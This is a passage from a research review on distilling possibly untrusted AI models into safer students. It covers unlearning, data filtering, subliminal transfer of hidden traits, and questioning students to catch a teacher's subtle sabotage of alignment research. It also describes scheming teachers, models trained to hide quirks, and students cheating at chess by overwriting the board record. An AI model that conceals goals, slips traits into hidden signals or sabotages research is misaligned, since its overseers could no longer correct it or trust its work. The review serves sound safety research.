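An experiment by Li, Zuo and colleagues gives this second worry some support. They distilled a model that had improved through reinforcement learning towards its own earlier version, and it lost almost exactly the gains it had made. When they used a larger teacher from the same family, which scored slightly higher than the student, the student fell to the same level as in the first test. On-policy distillation had evidently passed on the teacher's way of reasoning, whatever the teacher's score. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports a more welcome case,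 in which a student learned to keep its reasoning short like its teacher's, without any reward for solving tasks, and kept its performance. Both experiments show that a student can learn its teacher's way of working as well as its abilities, but neither looked at aims or deception.

Finally, something other than the trajectories might cause the misalignment. If training tends to produce a scheming model whenever the result is intelligent and appears to perform well, the student will become a schemer too, whatever the source of its training data. Greenblatt says this case may be "basically hopeless", especially if the student is a single consistent agent. The argument resembles Hubinger's about short programs, except that the tendency would come from ordinary training.

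### Making narrow models from general ones

Greenblatt wants to separate skills from dispositions. Developers who want a bounded system also need to separate some skills from others, which is the subject of *On the creation of narrow AI*, by Eric Michaud, Asher Parker-Sartori and Max Tegmark.

Their first experiments test whether a network can learn a narrow skill without learning broader ones. The network sees a string of 64 random bits and four switches. Each switch selects a different group of four bits, and the network has to say whether the selected bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. The easy versions of the task have one switch on, which selects 4 bits, and the hard version has all four on, which selects 16. Of 40 networks trained on the four easy versions and the hard one together, 27 learned the hard one. None of the 40 trained on the hard version alone learned it, even after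 2 billion examples. The networks that succeeded probably learned to handle each group of four bits first and then combined the results.

If real skills depend on one another like this, developers may have to train a narrow model on broad data and then remove the skills they do not want. But Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and note that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad collection of text.

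They then tried to remove skills by pruning. In networks that had learned two separate families of these puzzles, they deleted as many units as they could while preserving the skill at one family. A little retraining could often bring back some of the skill at the other. Pruning worked better when they first trained the network on the wanted puzzles with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero. After that, they could not recover the unwanted skill, however much or little they pruned.

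Two more realistic tests compared pruning with distillation:

- For handwritten digits, the narrow skill was recognising even digits with 97% accuracy. Pruning a large network reached this with fewer units and less data than distillation did. Distillation and ordinary training could not do it reliably with fewer than 25 units.
- For language models, the narrow skill was predicting the text of Python programs. Pruning a model with about 1 billion parameters and then retraining it took much less data than distilling an 8-billion-parameter model into a new network.

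The comparison favours pruning partly because a pruned model keeps much of its earlier training, whereas these students started from random weights. Greenblatt's student would have a similar advantage if it began as a base model. Michaud and colleagues also did not test their digit and Python models on other tasks, so the models may have kept other skills even though they were smaller and good at the chosen task.

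In the Python tests, models that had lost randomly chosen parts did as well after moderate retraining as models that had lost the parts least important for Python. This is particularly discouraging for anyone who hopes to cut out unwanted skills. The pruning method apparently found no distinct set of Python components to keep, though a better method might find one.

Pruning has a further disadvantage for an untrusted model, since the pruned model consists of parts of the original and may keep whatever made the original dangerous. Greenblatt excludes methods that copy or imitate a model's internals because they would lose many of the safety advantages of learning from outputs alone. The method that did best in these experiments is therefore a poor fit for his purpose.

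Michaud and colleagues think the prospects for narrow AI depend on what makes today's models so general. If a model's ability is a large collection of separate mechanisms for particular tasks, developers should be able to transfer the ones they want and leave out the rest. If it comes mainly from a single general method, a narrow system as strong as a general one may be hard to build. The second case would favor Drexler's compact learner, which has to keep a general method of learning and drop almost everything else. But the narrow specialists he would make from copies of it would still contain that general method unless developers found a way to remove it after training.

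## Keeping unwanted knowledge out of the student

Unlearning takes little compute, because developers briefly retrain a finished model to do badly on the unwanted subject and normally on everything else. The model can then appear to lack the knowledge in tests, but a few steps of further training on the subject usually bring it back. Anyone who can download the model can restore the knowledge this way, and developers who continue training the model may do so by accident.

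### Why the right outputs are not enough

Bruce W. Lee and eight colleagues began *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with an idealised form of unlearning, in which a model learns to behave exactly like one that never saw the unwanted material. They call the second model an oracle. They ran the experiment on two small models:

| | Language test | Arithmetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 million | 300 million |
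| Wanted skill | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Unwanted skill | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Training used to bring the skill back | About 8 million tokens | About 2 million tokens |

The procedure had five steps:

1. Train a reference model on both skills.
2. Train an oracle without the unwanted skill.
3. Train the reference model to match the oracle's probabilities on all the data, including the unwanted part.
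4. Train a new student, whose weights start at random, to match the oracle in the same way.
5. Train all three models on the unwanted skill for 500 steps. Repeat this at ten learning rates and count the fastest recovery.

After the third step, the reference model's outputs were almost identical to the oracle's, even on Korean text. But the reference model relearned the unwanted skill much faster than the oracle did, while the student that had started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle. Both students had learned the same behaviour from the same teacher, so the difference came from the weights they started with. To show that knowledge is gone, someone therefore has to try to bring it back as well as test the model's answers.

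This limits what developers can achieve by distilling a powerful model back into its own base model, as Greenblatt suggests. The base model would keep whatever it learned in pretraining. In his post for Redwood Research, he favours controlling knowledge by starting the student from random weights or from a weaker base model with less knowledge of the world. Such a student would presumably cost more to train.

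### Unlearning first, then distilling

Developers don't usually have an oracle, so the researchers replaced it with a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning. They tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the model's error on unwanted data while lowering it on wanted data. MaxEnt trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens on unwanted data. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's internal activity on that data in a random direction.

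They then distilled each unlearned model into a student that started with random weights, using the original training data. The data still contained the Korean text or multiplication problems, but the teacher's predictions for them were now useless. The students relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

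The student's robustness depended on the quality of its teacher. In the arithmetic test, MaxEnt cut the teacher's accuracy on multiplication and division, the unwanted skill, from 87% to 1.3%, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%. RMU cut them to 6.8% and 62%, and its student was less robust.

Deleting the unwanted examples from the student's training data may be simpler than changing the teacher, but it did not stop the student from picking up the unwanted skill in a preliminary experiment with simple stories. It worked better in the language test, where English and Korean text have little in common.

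In an online discussion of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one of the researchers explained the failure with an example. Suppose a company has data centres in cities Y and Z, and developers want to hide the one in Y. They delete every sentence about it but keep "The company has a data centre in Z". When predicting the last word, the teacher might give Z a probability of 50% and Y 40%, so a student trained to match those probabilities learns about both. In much the same way, Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise a digit that was absent from its training examples. Training on text sampled from the teacher should be safer in this respect, because the student could learn about Y only if the teacher wrote "Y".

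Fabien Roger, who also works on unlearning, doubted that unlearning the teacher adds much to filtering. He suspected that a method like RMU makes the model produce noise when it detects harmful text and otherwise leaves its predictions almost unchanged. If so, the sentence about city Z would still reveal city Y, and a classifier that needs little compute could do the same job. The researcher guessed that small changes in predictions on harmless text matter, but neither had tested this.

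### Trading computing for robustness

In these experiments, training a student from random weights took about as much computing as training a model on filtered data. The researchers therefore developed a cheaper method called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The student starts as a damaged copy of the unlearned model, and distillation repairs it. The damage follows a formula:

`new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × noise`

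Here α runs from 0 to 1 and sets the amount of damage, while β sets the strength of the noise. When α is 0 the weights do not change, and when α and β are both 1 they are completely random. For example, if a weight is 0.50, the noise is −0.20, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the new weight is 0.20 − 0.012, or 0.188. Most of the change comes from shrinking the old weight. In the experiments, α also had much more effect than β.

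The researchers distilled until the student regained at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted skill or had seen all the original training data once. More damage made the unwanted skill harder to relearn but the wanted skill slower to restore. With α at 0.6, distillation took about 35% of the original training data in the language test and 20% in the arithmetic test. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports that UNDO, at its strongest setting, was as robust as retraining with perfect filtering and used 60–80% as much computing. Developers had to label only 0.01% of the data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

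The results were less impressive with less computing. Roger pointed out that closing half the robustness gap between ordinary unlearning and filtering took about 30% of the computing needed to train from scratch, which he called "brutally expensive". He had hoped for nearly full robustness at 1%. The researchers replied that AI companies probably have faster ways to distil, and that a company already planning to distil a model would need little extra computing to apply unlearning to the teacher first.

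Lee has since become more pessimistic about low-compute methods. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* argues that the same weights support many behaviours, so removing one ability thoroughly means rebuilding much of the network. Lee suspects that no method can do this with little compute in today's networks. Damaging the weights seems necessary to him, but it doesn't guarantee that the ability is gone.

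### The hazardous-knowledge test

The language and arithmetic tests use skills that are easy to tell apart. For a more realistic test, the researchers used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), whose multiple-choice questions stand in for hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and computer security. They applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They could repair only limited damage because they distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion used to train the original.

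| Damage (α) | Score on MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so the last model did no better than guessing. The researchers used an α of 0.25 for the main comparison. UNDO made the hazardous knowledge harder to relearn than unlearning alone did, but it was roughly level with other robust methods after accounting for the loss of general ability. The researchers attribute this to the short repair, which is plausible, but nobody has shown that the clear advantage in the small tests holds for a large model.

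The attacks varied, but all of them consisted of further training for at most 500 steps. The experiments did not test whether a model could use the unwanted knowledge when someone supplied it in a prompt, or whether a misaligned teacher could deliberately pass it on. In these experiments, "robust" also means only that a model relearns slowly. Even the arithmetic oracle, which had never learned to multiply or divide, reached about 50% accuracy under the same attack.

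### Filtering the training data from the start

A model that never sees unwanted material in training doesn't need to unlearn it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first checked documents for words associated with hazardous biology, and about 92% passed. The strictest version of the filter removed all the rest, while other versions used a small classifier to decide which of them to remove. Running the classifier added less than 1% to the computing used for training.

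The filtered models scored close to chance on one form of the hazardous-biology questions and showed no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects. They resisted relearning the material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times more than models protected by the best methods applied after training did. Training on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those methods, but did not affect the filtered models. This is encouraging for developers who plan to train a model further after removing knowledge from it.

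Filtering did not protect against information supplied after training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and put a passage containing the answer in front of each one, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text, stopped models from using the passages, but no defence withstood the combination of further training and supplied passages. A model that can search the web can therefore make up for much of what its training left out, unless developers also control what it receives afterwards, as Drexler's knowledge metering is meant to do. The ability to use supplied information can also be useful, because a company could connect the same model to a restricted database for trusted users only.

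Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than dispositions. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests does not require precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering can remove facts needed for a dangerous plan but will not reliably remove a model's tendency to make such plans.

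#### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data, so that a mostly harmless document could stay in. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model's performance on medical text with one seven-thousandth of the compute. It needed about one thirtieth of the compute to match a model trained with document filtering. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

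Undoing token filtering at that size took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues had found. The two experiments used different subjects and measures, but the gap suggests that the benefit of filtering depends heavily on how developers do it.

Roger had also suggested using unlearning methods during pretraining, and one of the researchers recalled hearing that this harmed general ability. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried something very similar. They removed medical documents, then used some of them as negative examples: after every 50 ordinary training steps, one step made the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model:

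| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with negative examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

With the negative examples, recovering the unwanted knowledge in the largest model took 20 times as much text as with filtering alone, and general ability suffered little. But that text was only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining, so the protection is still small in absolute terms.

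Filtering has also proved fragile in specialised models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. The models got worse at viral proteins and hardly changed on others, but further training on the missing data restored the lost performance at modest cost. They estimate that the computing needed to reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* is also cheap for anyone who already has suitable training text. O'Brien and colleagues expect collecting that text to be the main obstacle, since it may take money and expert help.

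### What developers must know in advance

All these methods require developers to specify what to leave out. A filter needs a rule for recognising dangerous text, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes labelling enough data accurately as a critical problem. It describes an alternative called knowledge localisation, which trains a chosen part of the network to hold the unwanted knowledge so that developers can delete that part later. One such method worked even when developers had identified only half of the harmful examples, but developers still have to choose the subject before training begins.

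Unlearning followed by distillation lets developers decide what to remove after they have trained the capable model. Lee argues that harmful abilities often arise from unexpected combinations of harmless knowledge, which nobody would have thought to filter. Developers can observe what the capable model does, suppress the behaviour they dislike, test again, and distil only when they are satisfied. If they filter the training data instead, they see the effect only after training. Roger replied that testing the model's behaviour may not reveal whether unlearning has covered all the relevant text, so repeated testing may help less than it seems.

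Developers also need to know which useful skills depend on the unwanted knowledge. Medicine overlaps with biology, and removing one damages the other. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model, the error rose by 1.27 (in their measure) on medical questions and by 0.44 on biology questions, but barely changed on general questions. Adding negative examples raised the increases for medicine and biology to 4.09 and 0.59. These losses are easy to find because biology is an obvious related subject to test. A dependence that nobody expects, like the one between easy and hard puzzles in Michaud and colleagues' experiments, might go unnoticed until the model fails at something important.

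Distillation may reduce the capability lost by filtering training data. Greenblatt imagines a student that knows very little about AI. Removing everything about AI from the capable model's original training data might have made that model much worse, perhaps because understanding AI helped it learn to act as an effective agent. Once the model exists, developers can have it demonstrate other skills without mentioning AI. But they would still struggle to predict which facts the student will need, and Greenblatt expects this to tempt them to add more knowledge back.

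The hardest thing to judge is what a student could work out for itself. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from English web pages with only occasional French phrases. The protein experiments show a similar effect. When Maiwald and colleagues enlarged their models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Models that had seen no proteins labelled as viral achieved about 36% of that improvement, though the estimate ranges from 13% to 60%. These models had presumably learned something general about proteins that also applied to viral ones.

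A student may be able to pick up more unwanted knowledge than a model trained on filtered text, because its teacher has that knowledge. Greenblatt asks whether a student could infer the teacher's unwritten thoughts from the steps the teacher took. A student that had read nothing about AI might learn a good deal about it from how its teacher solved problems. A scheming teacher could also hide facts in its work on purpose.

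The language-model experiments provide little evidence about this kind of inference, because they used models with at most 6.9 billion parameters and mainly measured text prediction and short answers. A much more capable student could infer facts that these models would have had to memorise. Lee thinks removing knowledge would still help, because a model that has to work something out is easier to catch than one that has already learned it. In his example, a model with a hidden goal of infiltrating safety research would first have to work out where researchers discuss it, and developers could read that reasoning. He acknowledges that this depends on the model continuing to reason in ordinary language.

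## Checking what the student inherited from its teacher

Greenblatt's worry that a student could pick up its teacher's traits from harmless trajectories now has considerable experimental support. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in a July 2025 preprint, *Subliminal Learning*, which *Nature* published in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In subliminal learning, a student acquires one of its teacher's traits from data unrelated to the trait, so a developer could read every line of the data and find nothing wrong.

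### The basic experiment

Many researchers have repeated the experiment. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. Throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
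4. Train the student on the remaining lists. The student is a copy of the same model, but without the instruction.
5. Ask the student questions such as "What is your favourite animal?"

In the original experiment, the student named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with a baseline of about 12%, according to the Particle.news summary *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through simple math problems.

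Cloud and colleagues tried to find the trait in the data by asking other language models to judge the lists of numbers and by giving a model the lists as examples in its prompt. Neither method identified it, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026). Shuffling the numbers across the teacher's answers greatly weakened the effect, which suggests that the signal was mostly in the order of the numbers.

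Cloud and colleagues also used a misaligned teacher. They removed numbers with negative associations from its lists, but the student still became misaligned and produced harmful answers, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper (*人工知能:LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない*, 2026).

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose a teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher then changes its weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output changes by about JΔ, where J records how much each output responds to each weight. If the student trains to match the new output by reducing the squared error, its first step is in the direction JᵀJΔ. The extent to which that step follows the teacher's own change is

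`Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²`

which is a square and so cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or at right angles to it, but never away. This holds for any input, so removing all mention of owls does not prevent it.

For example, imagine a model with two weights, u and v, that both start at 0. Its output is u + v, and its preference for owls is v. The teacher raises v to 1, so its output also becomes 1. A student trained only to output 1 raises both weights equally until each is 0.5, so its preference for owls rises from 0 to 0.5. In a different model, the preference for owls might depend on a third weight that has no effect on the output, and the same training would leave that preference at 0.

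The theorem covers only one sufficiently small step. Madl (2026) points out in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that the theorem shows that a trait can pass to the student, but not how much of it will.

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and some extra outputs with no task. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started with the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. In Madl's version of this experiment, the student then recognised digits much more often than by guessing. The effect did not appear when the student and teacher started with different random weights.

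#### How strict the condition is

Language models follow the same pattern, though less strictly. Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference did not transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They did find transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which share a starting point but were trained differently afterward.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the condition more systematically with Pythia, a family of small language models. They trained students on number lists and measured how much more likely each student became to name the teacher's favourite animal than a control student was:

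| What teacher and student shared | Students that exceeded every control | Median increase among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Shared starting weights are therefore not strictly necessary, but the effect is far weaker without them.

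The difference was much less clear in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's probabilities. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and models with the same origin had no consistent advantage. The student could learn from the probability the teacher gave to "bear" even when the word never appeared in the text. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the probabilities the student learned from, almost nothing passed from a 160-million-parameter model to one with 410 million. Developers may not know which words to leave out for a more complicated trait.

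### What can pass to the student

Much of this research uses favourite animals because they are easy to measure. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out a weakness in such tests: a student that acquired only the idea of an owl, without any liking for owls, might still mention them more often.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complex traits, using teachers and students made from the same model. They trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A model from another family learned nothing about counting from the same kind of data, although it could learn the task when trained on it directly.

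In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for no other prompts.

In the test most relevant to safety, models played against a chess program so strong that they could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the record of the board. After training on number lists from a teacher that almost always tried to cheat, students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the tendency. Mentioning a concept more often would not explain this result. But each student played only 64 games, and Dubiński and colleagues claim only that such transfer is possible, not that it is common. They also trained the chess students on the teacher's probabilities,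 which carry more information than the numbers alone.

#### The dispute about the mechanism

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the student mostly learns a single steering vector, a fixed pattern that shifts the model's internal activity in one direction. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its activity in roughly this way, and training the student on number lists the teacher then writes produces a similar shift in the student. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher as it wrote the lists, the student picked up almost none of the preference for cats. Different models represent the same concept with different patterns, which would explain why traits pass poorly between them.

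A single vector may not explain everything. Dubiński and colleagues trained one directly for the letter-counting task, and it reached only 48.8%. It also got every count above the training range wrong, whereas the best subliminal student got 11.1% of those right.

Nief and colleagues are more sceptical about the effect as a whole. They attribute it to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually faded when they tested the student with a different system prompt from the one used in training. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with its training prompt and 12.9% with no prompt, compared with a normal rate of 8.9%. Tang and colleagues have since produced the effect in a small model while training all its weights, so LoRA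 is not essential. But the dependence on prompts suggests that developers should include the training prompts when they test a student.

### The cheapest student is the most exposed

In the cheapest version of Greenblatt's scheme, developers copy a powerful model's skills back into its own base model. The teacher and student then have the same starting weights, which is when subliminal learning is strongest. Developers cannot rely on filtering the trajectories to stop the student from inheriting a trait, because the trait may not appear in any of them.

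In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) at Redwood Research tested whether students would reveal quirks that their teachers had been trained to hide. The teachers were 14 models that other researchers had made from Llama-3.3-70B, with quirks such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Prasanna and colleagues distilled each teacher's answers to ordinary chat questions into the original Llama model. When pressed about hidden goals, the students revealed the quirk in 65% of answers on average, compared with 22% for the teachers. A smaller Llama student that did not share the teachers' base model revealed it in only 18%.

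Deleting every training example that showed the quirk made no significant difference. One quirk was becoming much peppier as a conversation went on, which a single answer cannot show. Students trained only on single answers still described this quirk more than 80% of the time.

A student with fresh random weights or a different base model should avoid most of this, but it costs more to train and is not completely safe. In another experiment, Prasanna and colleagues trained a Llama student on chat answers and mathematics solutions from a Qwen teacher that had a favourite animal. They removed every answer that mentioned animals, but the student still named the teacher's favourite 34% of the time. Ordinary text may transfer simple preferences between model families better than number lists do.

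#### Whether damaging the weights would help

Developers might add noise to the base model's weights before distillation, as UNDO does to make unlearning last. This could be a less expensive compromise, but there appears to be no published measurement of whether it breaks the link between teacher and student.

In the nearest experiment, Hadley and Gultepe added noise to a model and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Subliminal learning became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. They take this as evidence that the signal travels through accidental connections in the weights, which teacher and student shared. Adding noise to the student alone would make the two models differ, so it might well weaken the effect instead.

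In the Pythia results, models that began with identical weights but saw their training data in different orders passed on much less than identical models, but more than models that shared neither starting weights nor data order. As a rough guide, partial damage may therefore reduce the transfer without eliminating it. UNDO's damage also mostly shrinks the weights, so the student would keep much of their original pattern.

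### Possible remedies

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, keep the student close to its original behaviour early in training. They minimise

`imitation loss + λ × difference from the original model's predictions`

where λ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to 0. They tested this on models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. With number lists, ordinary training raised the average probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal by 3.0 percentage points, and their method raised it by 0.2. With mathematics solutions, the rise fell from 3.32 points to 0.85, while the average gain in mathematics fell only from 23.0 points to 22.2. The results varied, however. One Llama model lost 7.3 points of its mathematics gain, and a Gemma model still acquired almost a third of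 the preference.

Prasanna and colleagues compared other remedies in their experiment with a Qwen teacher:

| Change to the training data | Student names the teacher's favourite animal | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 77% |
| The student rewords the questions | 22% | 78% |
| The student rewords the answers a section at a time | 11% | 73% |
| The student rewords whole answers | 5% | 53% |
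| 1,000 examples repeated 16 times, instead of 16,000 used once | 2% | About the same |

The last remedy looks very good, but Prasanna and colleagues do not know why it works. It may not work for on-policy distillation. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found that a few hundred texts, each reused many times, passed on about 90% as much of a preference as 20,000 texts did.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, is to instruct the student during training to show the unwanted trait. The student can then learn to link the trait to the instruction, and may not show it once the instruction is gone. This worked well when the instruction named the right animal, but much less well when it referred only to animals in general. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, instead limit how far the student's internal activity can drift in the direction of a particular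 trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing preventive methods, including inoculation prompting, require developers to know which trait they are trying to block. With an untrusted model, developers often would not know this.

Several rounds of self-distillation may not quickly remove a bad disposition. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed traits through chains of students, each learning from the one before. Traits that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones.

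#### Testing the finished student

Developers can also look for inherited traits after training, but which test works depends on how the trait reached the student. Madl found that some preferences pass to the student through the part of the model that turns its internal activity into words, and developers can detect these by looking for words that have become unusually likely. But when a teacher tended to agree with users' false claims, its student acquired about 63% of the effect through other parts of the network, and four different checks missed it. Developers who use the wrong check could therefore wrongly conclude that the student didn't inherit a trait.

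Tests should cover more than the teacher's known traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often become more likely to show related traits. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that a trait can rise and fall during training, so a test of only the final version may miss it.

### When skills pass and safety training does not

A student can also gain its teacher's abilities without its safeguards. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), its developers included 106,000 prompts labelled as safe or unsafe in a stage of its reinforcement learning. They then trained smaller Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 of its outputs. They used no reinforcement learning on these students and documented no separate safety training for them.

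*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared five such models before and after distillation, using one type of attack designed to make a model answer harmful requests. Attacks on Llama-3.1-70B succeeded 7.9% of the time before distillation and 58.6% afterwards. That model had already had some safety training, and distillation evidently weakened its effect. Two of the other models became more resistant, and two changed little.

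This need not conflict with subliminal learning, because DeepSeek-R1 and its students came from different base models, so its dispositions were less likely to pass to them unnoticed. A student also has little chance to learn when to refuse if its training data consists mostly of solved problems. Developers who carefully select trajectories for useful skills could create the same gap in what the student learns about refusal.

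Developers can often repair missing refusals with further training. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that after extra safety training, DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled students refused harmful requests better than they had before it, and better than the models they were built from. The benefit was uneven: on a test of recognising risky content, DeepSeek-R1 improved by 20.29% and its smallest student by only 5.34%. Success at restoring refusals also gives little reason to think that the same training would remove a hidden aim.

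### Questioning the student during training

Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research also suggests a way to catch bad trajectories that get past the filter. Suppose a teacher sabotages some of its alignment research too subtly for developers to notice. The student goes through three stages as it trains on this work:

1. At first it is honest but too weak to understand the sabotage.
2. Later it understands the sabotage but has not yet become a schemer.
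3. Finally it has absorbed the behaviour and may lie about it.

Developers would question the student throughout training, hoping to catch the second stage. They could save the most suspicious trajectories until last, so that the student is as capable as possible before it sees them. They could also train it to be honest about things it has just learned to understand. Greenblatt suggests asking the questions in a very different format from the trajectories, because the student may then be less likely to answer as its teacher would.

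The proposal depends on the bad trajectories being the only cause of serious misalignment. If the student acquires the teacher's aims subliminally, or training tends to produce schemers anyway, the student may never be honest while also understanding the problem. Even an honest student might give the answer it expects a human to believe. Greenblatt also doubts that the student's answers alone would convince sceptics. They would be more useful if they led developers to specific trajectories with faults that people could see for themselves. Developers could then remove those trajectories and train again.

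Prasanna and colleagues' experiment is the closest test so far. They questioned students at many points during training, and for a few quirks the rate of disclosure rose sharply and then fell. They suspect that these students learned about the quirk quickly and learned to hide it more slowly. The fall largely disappeared when the teachers had never been trained to hide their quirks, which supports this explanation.

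An AI auditor that did not know what to look for read three answers from a student and identified at least the general topic of its quirk 78% of the time, against 38% for answers from a teacher. When the teacher had no quirk, students falsely described 12 of the 14 quirks in at most 1.5% of answers, but the rate was 16.5% for the other two.

However, these students described general quirks and did not have to point out sabotage in particular trajectories. The teachers also differed from a capable schemer, since they had only learned not to answer certain questions. When teachers had learned concealment by another training method, their students disclosed the quirk in only 7% of answers. Those teachers had most likely lost much of the knowledge of their own quirk, so they had little to pass on.

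The experiment worked best with a student that shared its teacher's base model, which is also the kind of student most likely to inherit bad dispositions. Developers might therefore do better to train two students, one from the teacher's base model for questioning and one from a different base model for practical work. This would add to the cost, and a powerful base model might already be able to hide what it had learned. A hostile teacher that could control the hidden signals in its outputs might also deliberately pass on traits or withhold the evidence developers were looking for.

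## Proving that a compressed model is acceptable

Testing can miss failures on inputs that developers don't try. A mathematical proof can cover every input, and proofs are generally easier when a model is small or has a simple structure. This is another reason to compress an untrusted AI's abilities into a small model, or to convert them into a form such as a decision tree or a computer program.

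### A theorem about an untrusted builder

Alek Westover's *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI*, posted on LessWrong in February 2025, describes a game between a person with limited computing power and a possibly hostile AI with unlimited computing power. The AI builds a model, f, that should match a target function, g, which gives the right yes-or-no answer to every n-bit input. Westover suggests thinking of g as a human's judgement, or as a trusted but slow team of people and AI systems. On one input, x\*, a wrong answer would be catastrophic. In Westover's example, someone asks whether a nuclear weapon made with kryptonite would ignite the atmosphere, and the model wrongly says it is safe to build.

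The game goes as follows:

1. Nature chooses g from a known class of functions and picks x\* at random from all possible inputs. The person knows neither of them.
2. The AI chooses f from the same class and hands it over.
3. The person examines f for a limited time. They can read its code, ask for g's answers to particular inputs and question the AI.
4. The person deploys f with a procedure that decides whether to flag each new input. The procedure can still consult the AI but can no longer ask for g's answers.

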